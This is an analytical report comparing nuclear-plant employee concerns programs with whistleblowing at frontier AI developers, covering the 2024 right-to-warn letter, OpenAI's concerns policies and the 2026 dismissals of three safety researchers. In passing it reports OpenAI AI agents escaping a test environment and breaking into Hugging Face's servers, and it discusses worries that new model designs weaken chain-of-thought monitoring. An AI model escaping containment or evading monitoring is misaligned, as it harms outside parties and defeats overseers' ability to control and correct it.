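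Little Harbor's early findings, reported in July 1997, were that the new concerns program did not follow its own manual, that some employees had lost confidence in it, and that it did not resolve concerns consistently. That summer Northeast also took action against two contractors in the group responsible for motor-operated valves, then decided the action was inappropriate and reversed it. Little Harbor investigated both this case and disciplinary measures in the training department. Northeast responded by creating an Executive Review Board to review every proposed reprimand, suspension, demotion or dismissal before it took effect and check for retaliation or the appearance of it.

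### The conditions for restart

Northeast proposed four criteria for restarting a reactor, and Little Harbor graded the plant against them:

- Employees were willing to raise concerns.
- Managers assessed and resolved those concerns effectively.
- The concerns program dealt with issues that other channels had not settled.
- Managers found and fixed parts of the organisation where people were afraid to speak.

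By April 1998 Little Harbor considered all four acceptable. It reported that 88% of the people it had contacted about the program would use it again. In the 2000 audit of the NRC's own dissent program, two-thirds of filers said they would use that program again. The comparison is rough, since the Millstone program also handled personnel complaints and the regulator was watching it closely.

The numbers of concerns, which Callan gives in the same paper, also moved in a hopeful direction:

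| | To the NRC | To the company | Company concerns per NRC allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 71 | 96 | 1.4 |
| 1997 | 74 | 199 | 2.7 |
| January and February 1998 | 10 | 47 | 4.7 |

Workers were bringing more concerns to the company, but the number they brought to the agency had not fallen through 1997. Callan's staff took the increase as evidence that workers were willing to use the internal channel. The company confirmed about 55% of the concerns it received in each year, 1996 and 1997, so the additional concerns do not seem to have been mostly trivial or mistaken.

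Other measures were less reliable. The company had identified 33 problem areas in mid-1997 and had nine left by March 1998, but it had also stopped counting areas where it intervened early. For this reason, NRC staff warned that the count might no longer be useful. Little Harbor had made about 111 recommendations by then and still needed to evaluate the company's response to 40 of them.

The commissioners authorised the newest reactor to restart on 15 June 1998. By then the concerns program had about 25 staff. The following January, Travers (1999) recommended ending the oversight in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, but warned that the new arrangements were still somewhat fragile. The agency had not yet decided what penalty to impose over the two valve contractors, and Travers expected it to do so only after the commissioners voted on his recommendation. Commissioner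 Diaz (1999) agreed in *Commissioner Diaz' Comments on SECY-99-010* that the company had shown seven months of sustained performance with little help from the overseer.

The Millstone case is good evidence that a determined regulator can repair a concerns program while a company's reactors are shut. It is weaker evidence that the program judged technical questions correctly. NRC inspectors read 18 case files and found the program's conclusions well supported, but the interviews and restart criteria mainly tested whether people spoke up and how managers treated them. An investigation of an engineer's concern about a valve, for example, could have been prompt, polite and confidential but still reached the wrong answer.

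### Watts Bar

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, runs the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. Concerns about the plant's working environment date back to at least 1997, when an NRC paper listed it among four sites whose allegations the agency's staff had examined more closely. By 2016, TVA was already under an order covering past problems with the working environment at all three of its nuclear stations. *Manufacturing.net*'s *Watts Bar Leads the Nation with Most Nuclear Plant Safety Complaints* (2016) reports that workers at the plant took 54 concerns to the NRC between 2012 and 2015, the second-highest total in the country.

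The NRC began reviewing the plant's working environment in 2015. On 4 January 2016, someone complained to TVA's inspector general about a hostile climate in the operations department, which runs the reactors. The TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Request for Final Action* (2017) records that the office investigated and passed what it learned to the NRC. Workers at most other plants would not have had this route, because most plant owners have no inspector general.

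On 23 March 2016 the NRC sent TVA a chilling-effect letter, a formal notice that workers appear afraid to raise concerns. It had concluded that operators did not feel free to raise concerns through every available channel. It added that people outside the control room may have unduly influenced some licensed operators (NRC, 2016). This was serious because operators must be able to stop a reactor when they think it is unsafe, whatever their managers prefer.

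Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Sets Nov. 2 Meeting on Watts Bar Work Environment* (2017) notes that the NRC had not found any serious safety violations at the plant. The agency acted solely because employees were afraid to raise concerns, before it could show that their fear had led to an unsafe decision. It asked TVA to assess the causes itself and send a plan within 30 days, and TVA's *Response to NRC Letter Concerning a Chilled Work Environment* (2016) arrived on 22 April.

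NRC inspectors returned to check the working environment that September. In April 2017 the inspector general published a consultant's assessment of TVA's own evaluation. In *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture*, Lochbaum (2017) concluded from the consultant's assessment that TVA had not restored a proper safety culture in almost 13 months. TVA and the NRC went to mediation in June, and the NRC issued another order, in which TVA agreed to a long list of changes. The two sides were still meeting about progress in October 2018, according to the Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*.

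Leverage may explain much of the difference from Millstone. Northeast could not restart its reactors until the regulator and an outside overseer were satisfied, whereas the NRC's 2016 letter asked TVA to investigate itself and submit a plan. But Watts Bar was already bound by earlier commitments, and workers were taking their concerns to the NRC in large numbers, which gave an earlier warning than any survey TVA commissioned after the letter.

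### Two orders at the Department of Energy

A commercial plant's concerns program may have to handle both an engineer's doubts about a calculation and the same engineer's complaint about a manager. The US Department of Energy, whose contractors run nuclear weapons sites and laboratories, addresses the two in separate orders. Order 442.1 covers employee concerns, including complaints of retaliation, and Order 442.2 covers differing professional opinions on technical issues.

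Suppose a contractor's engineer says that a waste tank is more likely to leak than the official estimate suggests, and a manager then takes the engineer off the project. The disagreement about the tank belongs under the second order, where reviewers can examine the calculation. The removal belongs under the first, where an investigator can ask why the manager did it. Whether the engineer is right about the tank does not determine whether the removal was retaliation.

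## The 2024 right-to-warn letter

A Millstone worker who distrusted the plant's concerns program could go to the NRC, which had the power to keep the reactors shut. Staff at frontier AI developers had no comparable regulator in 2024. On 4 June that year, 13 current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They asked the companies to let staff raise concerns about risk with outsiders and, as a last resort, disclose confidential information to the public.

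### Who signed and what prompted them

| Employer and status | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 |

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who signed by name. He had worked at Anthropic, which probably explains why some news reports, including one in Stars and Stripes (2024), listed Anthropic among the signatories' employers. No current Anthropic employee signed, openly or anonymously. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

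The letter grew out of Daniel Kokotajlo's resignation from OpenAI in April 2024, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. Kokotajlo had worked on forecasting in OpenAI's governance and safety teams, and thought the company was putting speed ahead of safety. In May he disclosed that he had refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him criticising OpenAI, and had expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Vox then reported that the company had pressed other departing staff to sign similar agreements. Kokotajlo organised the letter with Daniel Ziegler, who had left OpenAI in 2021. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had contacted Kokotajlo after the Vox story, represented the group behind the letter without charge.

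The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal that outsiders don't, including "the risk levels of different kinds of harm", and have only weak obligations to tell governments about it. Employees knew some of this, but their confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise concerns only with the company. The signatories also thought whistleblower law would not help much, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated. An employee who thinks an official risk estimate is wrong faces the same obstacles, although the signatories did not dispute any particular estimate.

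### What the four principles meant

William Saunders, a signatory who had spent three years at OpenAI, explained the letter's demands in his commentary *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He defines a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in the future. An engineer's concern that a model's safety tests were too easy would meet this definition, even if the engineer accused no one of breaking a rule.

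He also defines the type of information each principle covers. Confidential information is any non-public information about the company. Trade secrets and other intellectual property are the part of it that would help another organisation copy the company's systems and take away its competitive advantage.

| Principle | What an employee could disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No ban on risk-related criticism | Public information and personal opinions | Anyone |
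| 2. An anonymous process | Confidential information related to a concern | The board, regulators and an independent expert organisation |
| 3. A culture of open criticism | The same, except trade secrets and other intellectual property | The same bodies and the public |
| 4. No retaliation for going public | All confidential information related to a concern | The public, after other processes have failed |

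Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid risk-related criticism. It also would not punish such critics by interfering with a "vested economic benefit", such as shares they have already earned. Saunders quotes a broader version that protects any criticism of the company, so the signatories may have narrowed the wording before publication.

The second principle calls for a "verifiably anonymous" process, open to current and former employees. Saunders wanted each concern to reach all its recipients at once, so that no single person could suppress it. His example of a bad process is a phone line to one board member who can identify the caller and may want to keep embarrassing concerns quiet. In his good example, a concern goes to the whole board, to a regulator if it is relevant to the regulator's work, and to a technical expert at a government body.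 Ideally, the independent organisation would be credible enough to announce, without giving details, that it had received several concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on some issue.

The third principle would let employees speak publicly about risks as long as the company's trade secrets stayed protected. Saunders thought companies could define confidential information so broadly that staff could hardly discuss any concern. He imagined a company that encourages staff to post monthly about how their safety work is going, including the problems. The posts would be worthless if managers quietly reprimanded anyone who wrote something negative, because readers would see only the good news.

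The fourth principle goes furthest because it also covers trade secrets, but the signatories attached conditions. Employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. Once a company has an adequate anonymous process that reaches the same recipients as under the second principle, employees should use it first and go public only if it fails. Until then, they should remain free to take concerns to the public.

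The letter doesn't define when a process for raising concerns has failed. Saunders gives the example of a company whose policy promises a response within 30 days. An employee files a concern, hears nothing in that time, and then talks to a reporter while revealing as little confidential information as possible. He thinks this is acceptable, but he doesn't think it's acceptable for an employee to ignore the process and post a rant containing intellectual property.

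The fourth principle is easier to apply when the company doesn't reply than when it replies and disagrees. Suppose Eve thinks a model has reached a danger threshold, and on day 29 the company tells her it has considered her argument and still disagrees. Saunders writes that nobody should need the fourth principle if the other processes are "fair and responsive". By that test, Eve would probably have to keep the trade secrets to herself, even if the company is wrong. She could still argue her case in public under the third principle, but she may find it hard to persuade anyone if her evidence is among those secrets.

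### How the demands differ from a dissent channel

Under the signatories' proposal, an employee's argument would reach more people than it does under the NRC's procedure for differing professional opinions (DPOs), but none of those people would have to investigate it. The signatories did not ask for a review panel, a written reply, an appeal or a record of minority estimates.

The independent organisation comes closest to an NRC panel. Saunders wanted it, or a regulator, to evaluate concerns because neither would have the company's conflict of interest. But an NRC panel can interview staff and search records, and the letter does not give the organisation the right to do either. If the assessor who put the chance of an accident at 5% sent the organisation the test record, it could check the temperature, but the nine colleagues who said 0.1% would not have to explain why they thought the temperature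 didn't matter.

Saunders's 30-day response comes closest to a written reply, but it appears only in his example and only requires the company to indicate how it will address the concern. An employee who gets a poor answer cannot appeal within the process and can only take the argument to the public, who are less able to judge a technical dispute. The signatories also did not ask companies to publish dissenting estimates. A developer could therefore receive five objections to a finding of low risk and leave them all out of the system card, where it publishes its tests of a model and its conclusions.

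The letter also does not explain how recipients of an anonymous concern could ask the employee to clarify it, which an NRC panel can do through a surrogate.

Saunders, one of the signatories, wanted concerns handled in a way that did not depend on trusting the company, and called trust "a poor way to relate to any corporation". An internal dissent channel requires some trust, because the company appoints the reviewers and decides what to do with their findings. An internal procedure for current staff would also have been no use to the eight of the 13 signatories who had already left their companies. The letter does not rule out a panel or an appeal, however, since Saunders described its four demands as principles that companies and lawmakers would still have to work out in detail.

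### Objections to the letter

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information confidential, as Saunders accepted. The letter would keep trade secrets out of ordinary public criticism and require employees to try other routes before disclosing any. This is a reasonable compromise in principle, but someone has to decide what counts as a trade secret and when the other routes have failed. An employee who misjudges either could face a lawsuit, and a company has an incentive to interpret both in its own favour.

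The compromise is weaker on security. Suppose an employee knows a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. Under Saunders's definitions, information about a safety system is confidential but not intellectual property if the information gives the company no competitive advantage. The third principle would therefore seem to let the employee describe the flaw publicly before it is fixed. The warning against unnecessary disclosure appears only in the fourth principle. A better rule would also have protected details that could help an attacker, but let employees say that a serious flaw exists.

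The whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn thought existing law covered more than the signatories realised. Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024) summarises his view that about 45 states, including California, have public policy exceptions that can protect employees who take a concern to the authorities, even if nobody has broken the law. He believed these exceptions should cover an AI worker with "a valid concern that something could have a catastrophic impact".

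If Kohn is right, the signatories overstated the gap. But he was predicting how courts would treat AI workers, and an employee would have to risk their job to find out whether he was right. The word "valid" also matters, because an employer that disputes the risk will say the concern isn't valid.

Existing law did give some of them a way to challenge the exit agreements. In July 2024, whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that the company's agreements violated federal whistleblower law. As far as AIWI could establish, nobody has publicly disclosed whether the regulator acted on the complaint.

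Another complaint was about the letter's focus. *The Open Letter*, a commentary from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, expressed disappointment that former insiders had written about legal agreements instead of describing dangers such as bias, misinformation and loss of control over AI systems. The signatories mentioned these dangers only briefly and gave no example of a risk that a company had misjudged. They could reply that they wrote the letter because their agreements prevented them from going into detail, but readers then had to trust that there was something worth disclosing.

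### How the companies responded

OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and its "scientific approach to addressing risk", and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, pointed to an anonymous "Integrity Line" for employees, opened that April, and a safety committee set up in late May. Ziegler answered that it was hard to tell from outside how seriously OpenAI took its commitments, given the commercial pressure to move quickly. A company hotline meets only part of the second principle, since the signatories also wanted concerns to reach regulators and an independent organisation.

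Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* reported that Google and Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and AIWI found that Google did not answer other journalists either. In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements since 1 June and would not enforce those that staff had already signed.

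Companies acted soonest on the first principle, which concerned non-disparagement terms, but mostly not because of the letter. OpenAI had promised in May to drop its terms, and by McCandlish's account Anthropic began removing its own three days before the letter appeared. Press coverage of the exit agreements is a likelier cause, at least at OpenAI. The other principles took longer. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and legislators in Congress and several states later proposed or passed protections for AI whistleblowers.

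Nanda, who took the largest visible risk, still works at Google DeepMind, where he leads a research team. This is mildly encouraging, but one well-known researcher's experience is weak evidence of what would happen to a junior colleague. It also doesn't help the four OpenAI employees who chose to stay anonymous.

### From reporting risks to slowing development

Later collective statements by AI staff were mostly about what the companies were doing rather than how employees could object to it. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI*.

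*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest statement about risk, warned on 28 July that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" that research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or for any change to how staff raise concerns.

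A launch-day copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), shows 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total later reached 1,386. About 24% of the first-day signatories were anonymous, compared with 46% of those who signed the 2024 letter. Nanda and Ziegler signed both letters, and Ziegler was an Anthropic employee by the time of the second.

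Signing was safer this time because much of the industry's leadership agreed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a largely enthusiastic commentary, reproduces endorsements from both companies. It also cites estimates that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening. The staff totals are rough figures from LinkedIn. Employees who hadn't signed didn't necessarily disagree, since many may not have seen the statement.

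The signatories held very different views. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. The number of signatures doesn't show why each person signed, just as an average of risk estimates doesn't show the reasons behind them. Readers can learn those reasons only from the personal comments that a minority of signatories left.

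The broad wording also drew criticism. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of human extinction from AI, thought the signatories were playing down the danger. Mowshowitz agreed that they could have been more explicit but thought fewer people would have signed a blunter text. This is a drawback of collective statements, since an employee with an unusual estimate has to leave it out to get colleagues to sign.

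Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July statement, resigned on 8 September and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times, in a report first published by The New York Times, quotes an Anthropic employee who told colleagues, "It's what we've all been saying." Six employees across the leading companies said that some staff were urging executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards.

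Others began to publish their own estimates. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. This estimate covers the whole industry over ten years, so it doesn't directly contradict a company's finding that one model is safe to release. To compare the two, a reviewer would need to know how much of that risk Hubinger attributed to that model.

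Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the public pressure that week. He told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI might slow development, perhaps alongside other developers, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). His response addressed a general demand about pace, but staff still had no reasoned reply to any particular technical objection.

Two efforts that autumn resembled the 2024 letter more closely. In September Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to create stronger safeguards and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". The coalition would suit reports of noncompliance better than disputes over a risk estimate.

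In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the company's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they asked OpenAI to reaffirm that staff could raise concerns internally and externally, set clear rules for working with outside safety organisations, and keep its promise to embed independent auditors. These requests resemble the third principle of the 2024 letter, which also did not include a review panel or an appeal.

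*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. These warnings were not a joint statement and had no agreed list of demands. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the control problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profits first.

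An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Neither reply shows whether the employees were right about the models. The reported demands concerned release and training, but a dissent channel could examine the underlying dispute, which depends on what happened in tests and whether the safeguards worked.

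Anonymous sources in a news story can get the attention of executives and politicians, but nobody can question them about a test they think the company misread. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, as saying Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". A public hearing would let employees explain their evidence, but they would probably have to give up their anonymity.

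## OpenAI's concerns policy and the 2026 dismissals

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, four months after the right-to-warn letter and two months after two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), wrote to ask about its whistleblowing arrangements.

In its three-page policy, OpenAI (2024) told its officers, employees and extended workforce to report suspected misconduct and any violation of law or company policy. The AI safety entry in the policy's list of examples covered only violations of laws, regulations or company policies. If a safety test followed those rules, an engineer who thought it was too easy would have had no misconduct to report.

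Staff could raise concerns with a manager, the personnel department or the legal team, or use the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports at any hour. OpenAI banned staff from trying to identify anonymous reporters and from retaliating against anyone who raised a concern in good faith, even a mistaken one. It left staff free to contact government agencies. People who gave their names might hear about the result, depending on the case. OpenAI also asked staff not to investigate concerns themselves, a rule that suits suspected fraud better than an engineer's objection to a risk finding, which usually starts with the engineer's own analysis.

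Investigators handled reports of misconduct, and some categories went to the board's Audit Committee. Concerns about business or policy decisions, including product launches, went to the team responsible for the subject. An engineer's objection to a launch could therefore go to the people who had decided on the launch. The NRC tries to keep such people off its review panels.

Critics objected mainly to the legal team's role. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objected that reports went through the same lawyers who would have to defend the company against them. Staff could raise concerns elsewhere, but the legal team ran the dedicated mailbox and answered questions about the policy. This conflict of interest is most serious when a report could expose the company to a lawsuit. In a technical dispute, the bigger problem is that lawyers can't tell whether a test was too easy. Transformer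 also pointed out that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and that those dismissed could lose large future payouts.

### The 2026 revision

On 12 January 2026, OpenAI replaced the policy with a much longer one (OpenAI, 2026). The new policy moved the central role from Legal to a Compliance team and created a separate category for AI safety concerns. That category covers any good-faith concern that a model or product could harm customers, third parties or society. Its examples include weak safeguards, gaps in testing and new risks from a model's capabilities, so the engineer's objection now qualifies even if no rule was broken.

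OpenAI handles the two kinds of report differently:

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did someone break a law or policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
| Who looks into it | Investigators, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security | Compliance, with subject experts |
| Formal investigation | Yes, if the allegation is credible | No |
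| Acknowledgement | Within two business days, as a goal | No stated time |
| News of progress | Within 30 days, in normal circumstances | Notice when the review ends |
| Board committee it may reach | Audit Committee | Safety and Security Committee |

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new text the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company. It found that OpenAI had significantly or partially addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, though OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. AIWI welcomed the new deadlines, but the policy lists them only under misconduct. AIWI also found no appeal process, no statistics on how staff use the system and no clear account of how independent Compliance is.

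AIWI advises staff to see an outside lawyer before they report anything serious. It cites research finding that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But if nearly all whistleblowers tell their employer first, internal whistleblowers would make up most of these cases even if internal reporting were no riskier than reporting externally.

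### What the Preparedness Framework gives staff

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether a model is dangerous. It sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Models first go through automated tests, and the results go in a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. The group can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research.

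The group makes a "holistic judgment" about all the evidence, so test scores alone don't determine its finding. The group then advises the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the final decision and appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The chief executive can also decide without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

Under the framework, staff can request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, except for some highly sensitive information. They can also use the concerns policy to report possible violations of the framework or problems with how the company carries it out. OpenAI promises to track and "appropriately investigate" possible noncompliance. It also promises to record the group's reasoning, but it doesn't promise to show staff more than the summary or to record minority views.

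This version dates from April 2025 and appears to be the latest published. In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It lists "employee escalation" as one way to detect a safety incident but sets out no procedure for dissent. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

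OpenAI has been preparing a replacement for the 2025 framework since at least August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In the 2025 text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, which still linked to the announcement of the 2025 version. An employee who complained would have had trouble calling this a violation, because OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than a promise.

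### An engineer who thinks a finding is too low

Suppose the Safety Advisory Group decides that a new model is below the High threshold for cybersecurity. An engineer thinks the model would have crossed the threshold if the testers had given it better software tools, but nobody has broken a rule.

The engineer can start by requesting the summary. It may leave out which tools the testers used, the one detail that matters, and OpenAI could withhold that as sensitive. The engineer can then argue the point with colleagues, which is how OpenAI prefers to handle safety concerns because they often require a lot of context. OpenAI asks staff who disagree with an outcome to consider whether the decision had good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate behind it. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is fair for many decisions, but the engineer disputes the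 reasoning, and honest people can debate a bad test at length without noticing its flaw.

If that fails, the engineer can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line. Compliance will consult experts and ask whether the right people made the decision with enough information. This could work very well if the Safety Advisory Group never heard about the better tools, because Compliance can send the evidence to the group, to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. But if the group heard the argument and rejected it, Compliance can close the case without deciding who was right, because the procedure is designed to catch missing information rather than the bad judgment the engineer is complaining about.

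Compliance will tell the engineer when the review has ended. OpenAI doesn't promise written reasons, an independent panel or an appeal, and a concern doesn't delay the release. An NRC employee in the same position would get written reasons and, at least under the 2023 rules, a panel and an appeal, though a differing professional opinion doesn't delay anything either. OpenAI forbids retaliation against the engineer as long as the engineer reasonably believes the concern deserves more attention. The engineer may also go to government authorities without telling OpenAI. These include the California attorney general, for "potentially catastrophic safety issues".

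The engineer could try to report the disagreement as noncompliance with the framework. Under the framework, tests should approximate everything an attacker could get out of a model with the best software tools currently available, so using weaker tools may count as noncompliance. However, the 2026 concerns policy lists noncompliance as a safety concern, and OpenAI does not consider the review of a safety concern a formal investigation. An intentional violation counts as misconduct, so to be sure of an investigation, the engineer might have to accuse colleagues of breaking the rules on purpose, which would be unfair if they had only chosen their tools poorly.

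OpenAI's own caution may help the engineer more. OpenAI says in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it did so with Astra on 7 August 2026 and confirmed the Critical rating after more tests. By that standard, the engineer only has to show that the tests leave the question open. OpenAI's account attributes the change to new test results and expert assessments, and doesn't mention any employee who had argued for a higher rating.

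### The dismissals of 1 October

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, says he was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

OpenAI's reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and researchers can read this "chain of thought" for signs of cheating or other misbehaviour. Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, were also worried that newer designs could make models more capable but leave less of their reasoning in readable form. The three say they raised this inside the company. Dissent channels exist for this kind of disagreement about risk, since OpenAI could adopt such a design without breaking any rule.

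In September the press reported that Astra used a design of this sort, and OpenAI suspected a leak. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation published in Hindustan Times, reports that the company suspected the three of passing design details to an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set messages to disappear in the encrypted messaging app Signal. About a week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

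OpenAI's first statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, accused all three of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The researchers say they heard more specific reasons, and a different one for each of them:

| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and contact with a third party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job |
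| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property | He leaked nothing |
| Wang | Access to an executive's email inbox | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting, and she had asked it to remove it |

In a post that The Indian Express (2026) reprints, Korbak wrote that he received no details and nothing in writing. He believed the real reason for his dismissal was his months of warnings about monitoring.

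### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that they had acted within the company's working norms at the time. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they denied being the source of an article in The Information about the less readable designs and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. The letter adds that Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang had opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive concerned.

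They also thought the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure which outside contacts OpenAI still allowed. They wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had been unprecedented and that OpenAI was working out its internal rules as it went along. If so, someone could have followed the practice of July and still broken the rules that investigators applied in September.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day, in a note that Financial Express prints in full. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a serious breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. The dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns, they said, and OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising one. They added that the company is very forgiving of good-faith mistakes, which implies that they didn't consider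 these violations to be good-faith mistakes. They did not describe the breach of trust, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

The leaders also accepted much of what the letter asked for. They agreed that OpenAI should help preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models, and said the company was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. They praised the three for being willing to challenge ideas. Both sides accept that the three had spoken up about safety, and that OpenAI investigated and then dismissed them. They disagree about what the three did with sensitive information and whether that was why they were dismissed.

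Some evidence supports OpenAI's account. All three had criticised the industry in public. Balesni had put the chance that AI would kill all humans at more than 10%, and Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so. The company had tolerated this, at least until then. It also has a real reason to keep model designs secret, since a competitor could copy them.

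However, the reasons the researchers report are hard to reconcile, and OpenAI has given the public no details to settle the matter. The researchers say it didn't give them a written explanation either. OpenAI had already faced a dispute over a leak-related dismissal in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

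Mowshowitz found that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, while OpenAI's current staff kept quiet. Neither reaction is good evidence about what happened, because the outsiders were partly judging OpenAI by its record and employees might have stayed silent out of fear, loyalty or legal caution.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check what was in the messages or who approved them, and some of the messages no longer exist. Some other claims would be easier to settle. IT records should show whether Wang asked OpenAI to remove her access, and the board members and executives could confirm what they knew about the outside contacts. To judge OpenAI's motive, a reviewer would also need to know how it treated employees who handled information the same way but had not argued with it about safety. OpenAI has that information, and an outside reviewer could examine it without publishing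 any design secrets.

### Whether the concerns policy covered them

The policy protects staff who raise a safety concern internally or report one to an outside authority. It gives regulators, law enforcement and legislatures as examples of such authorities, and METR, a private nonprofit, is none of these. In its January announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that confidentiality agreements still prohibit staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The policy lists leaking to third parties and using unapproved communication channels as examples of misconduct, so Signal messages about model designs could violate it whatever the sender's motives. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI relied on those provisions.

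This leaves a gap for someone whose job includes talking to outside evaluators. Korbak could raise a concern with his managers under the policy, and he could discuss an investigation with METR because OpenAI had assigned him to it. But a frank conversation with METR about whether a new design was safe might fall outside both protections. A written list of what staff may share, and with whom, would have protected OpenAI as well as Korbak, because he could hardly have claimed to be following the norms if he had ignored the list.

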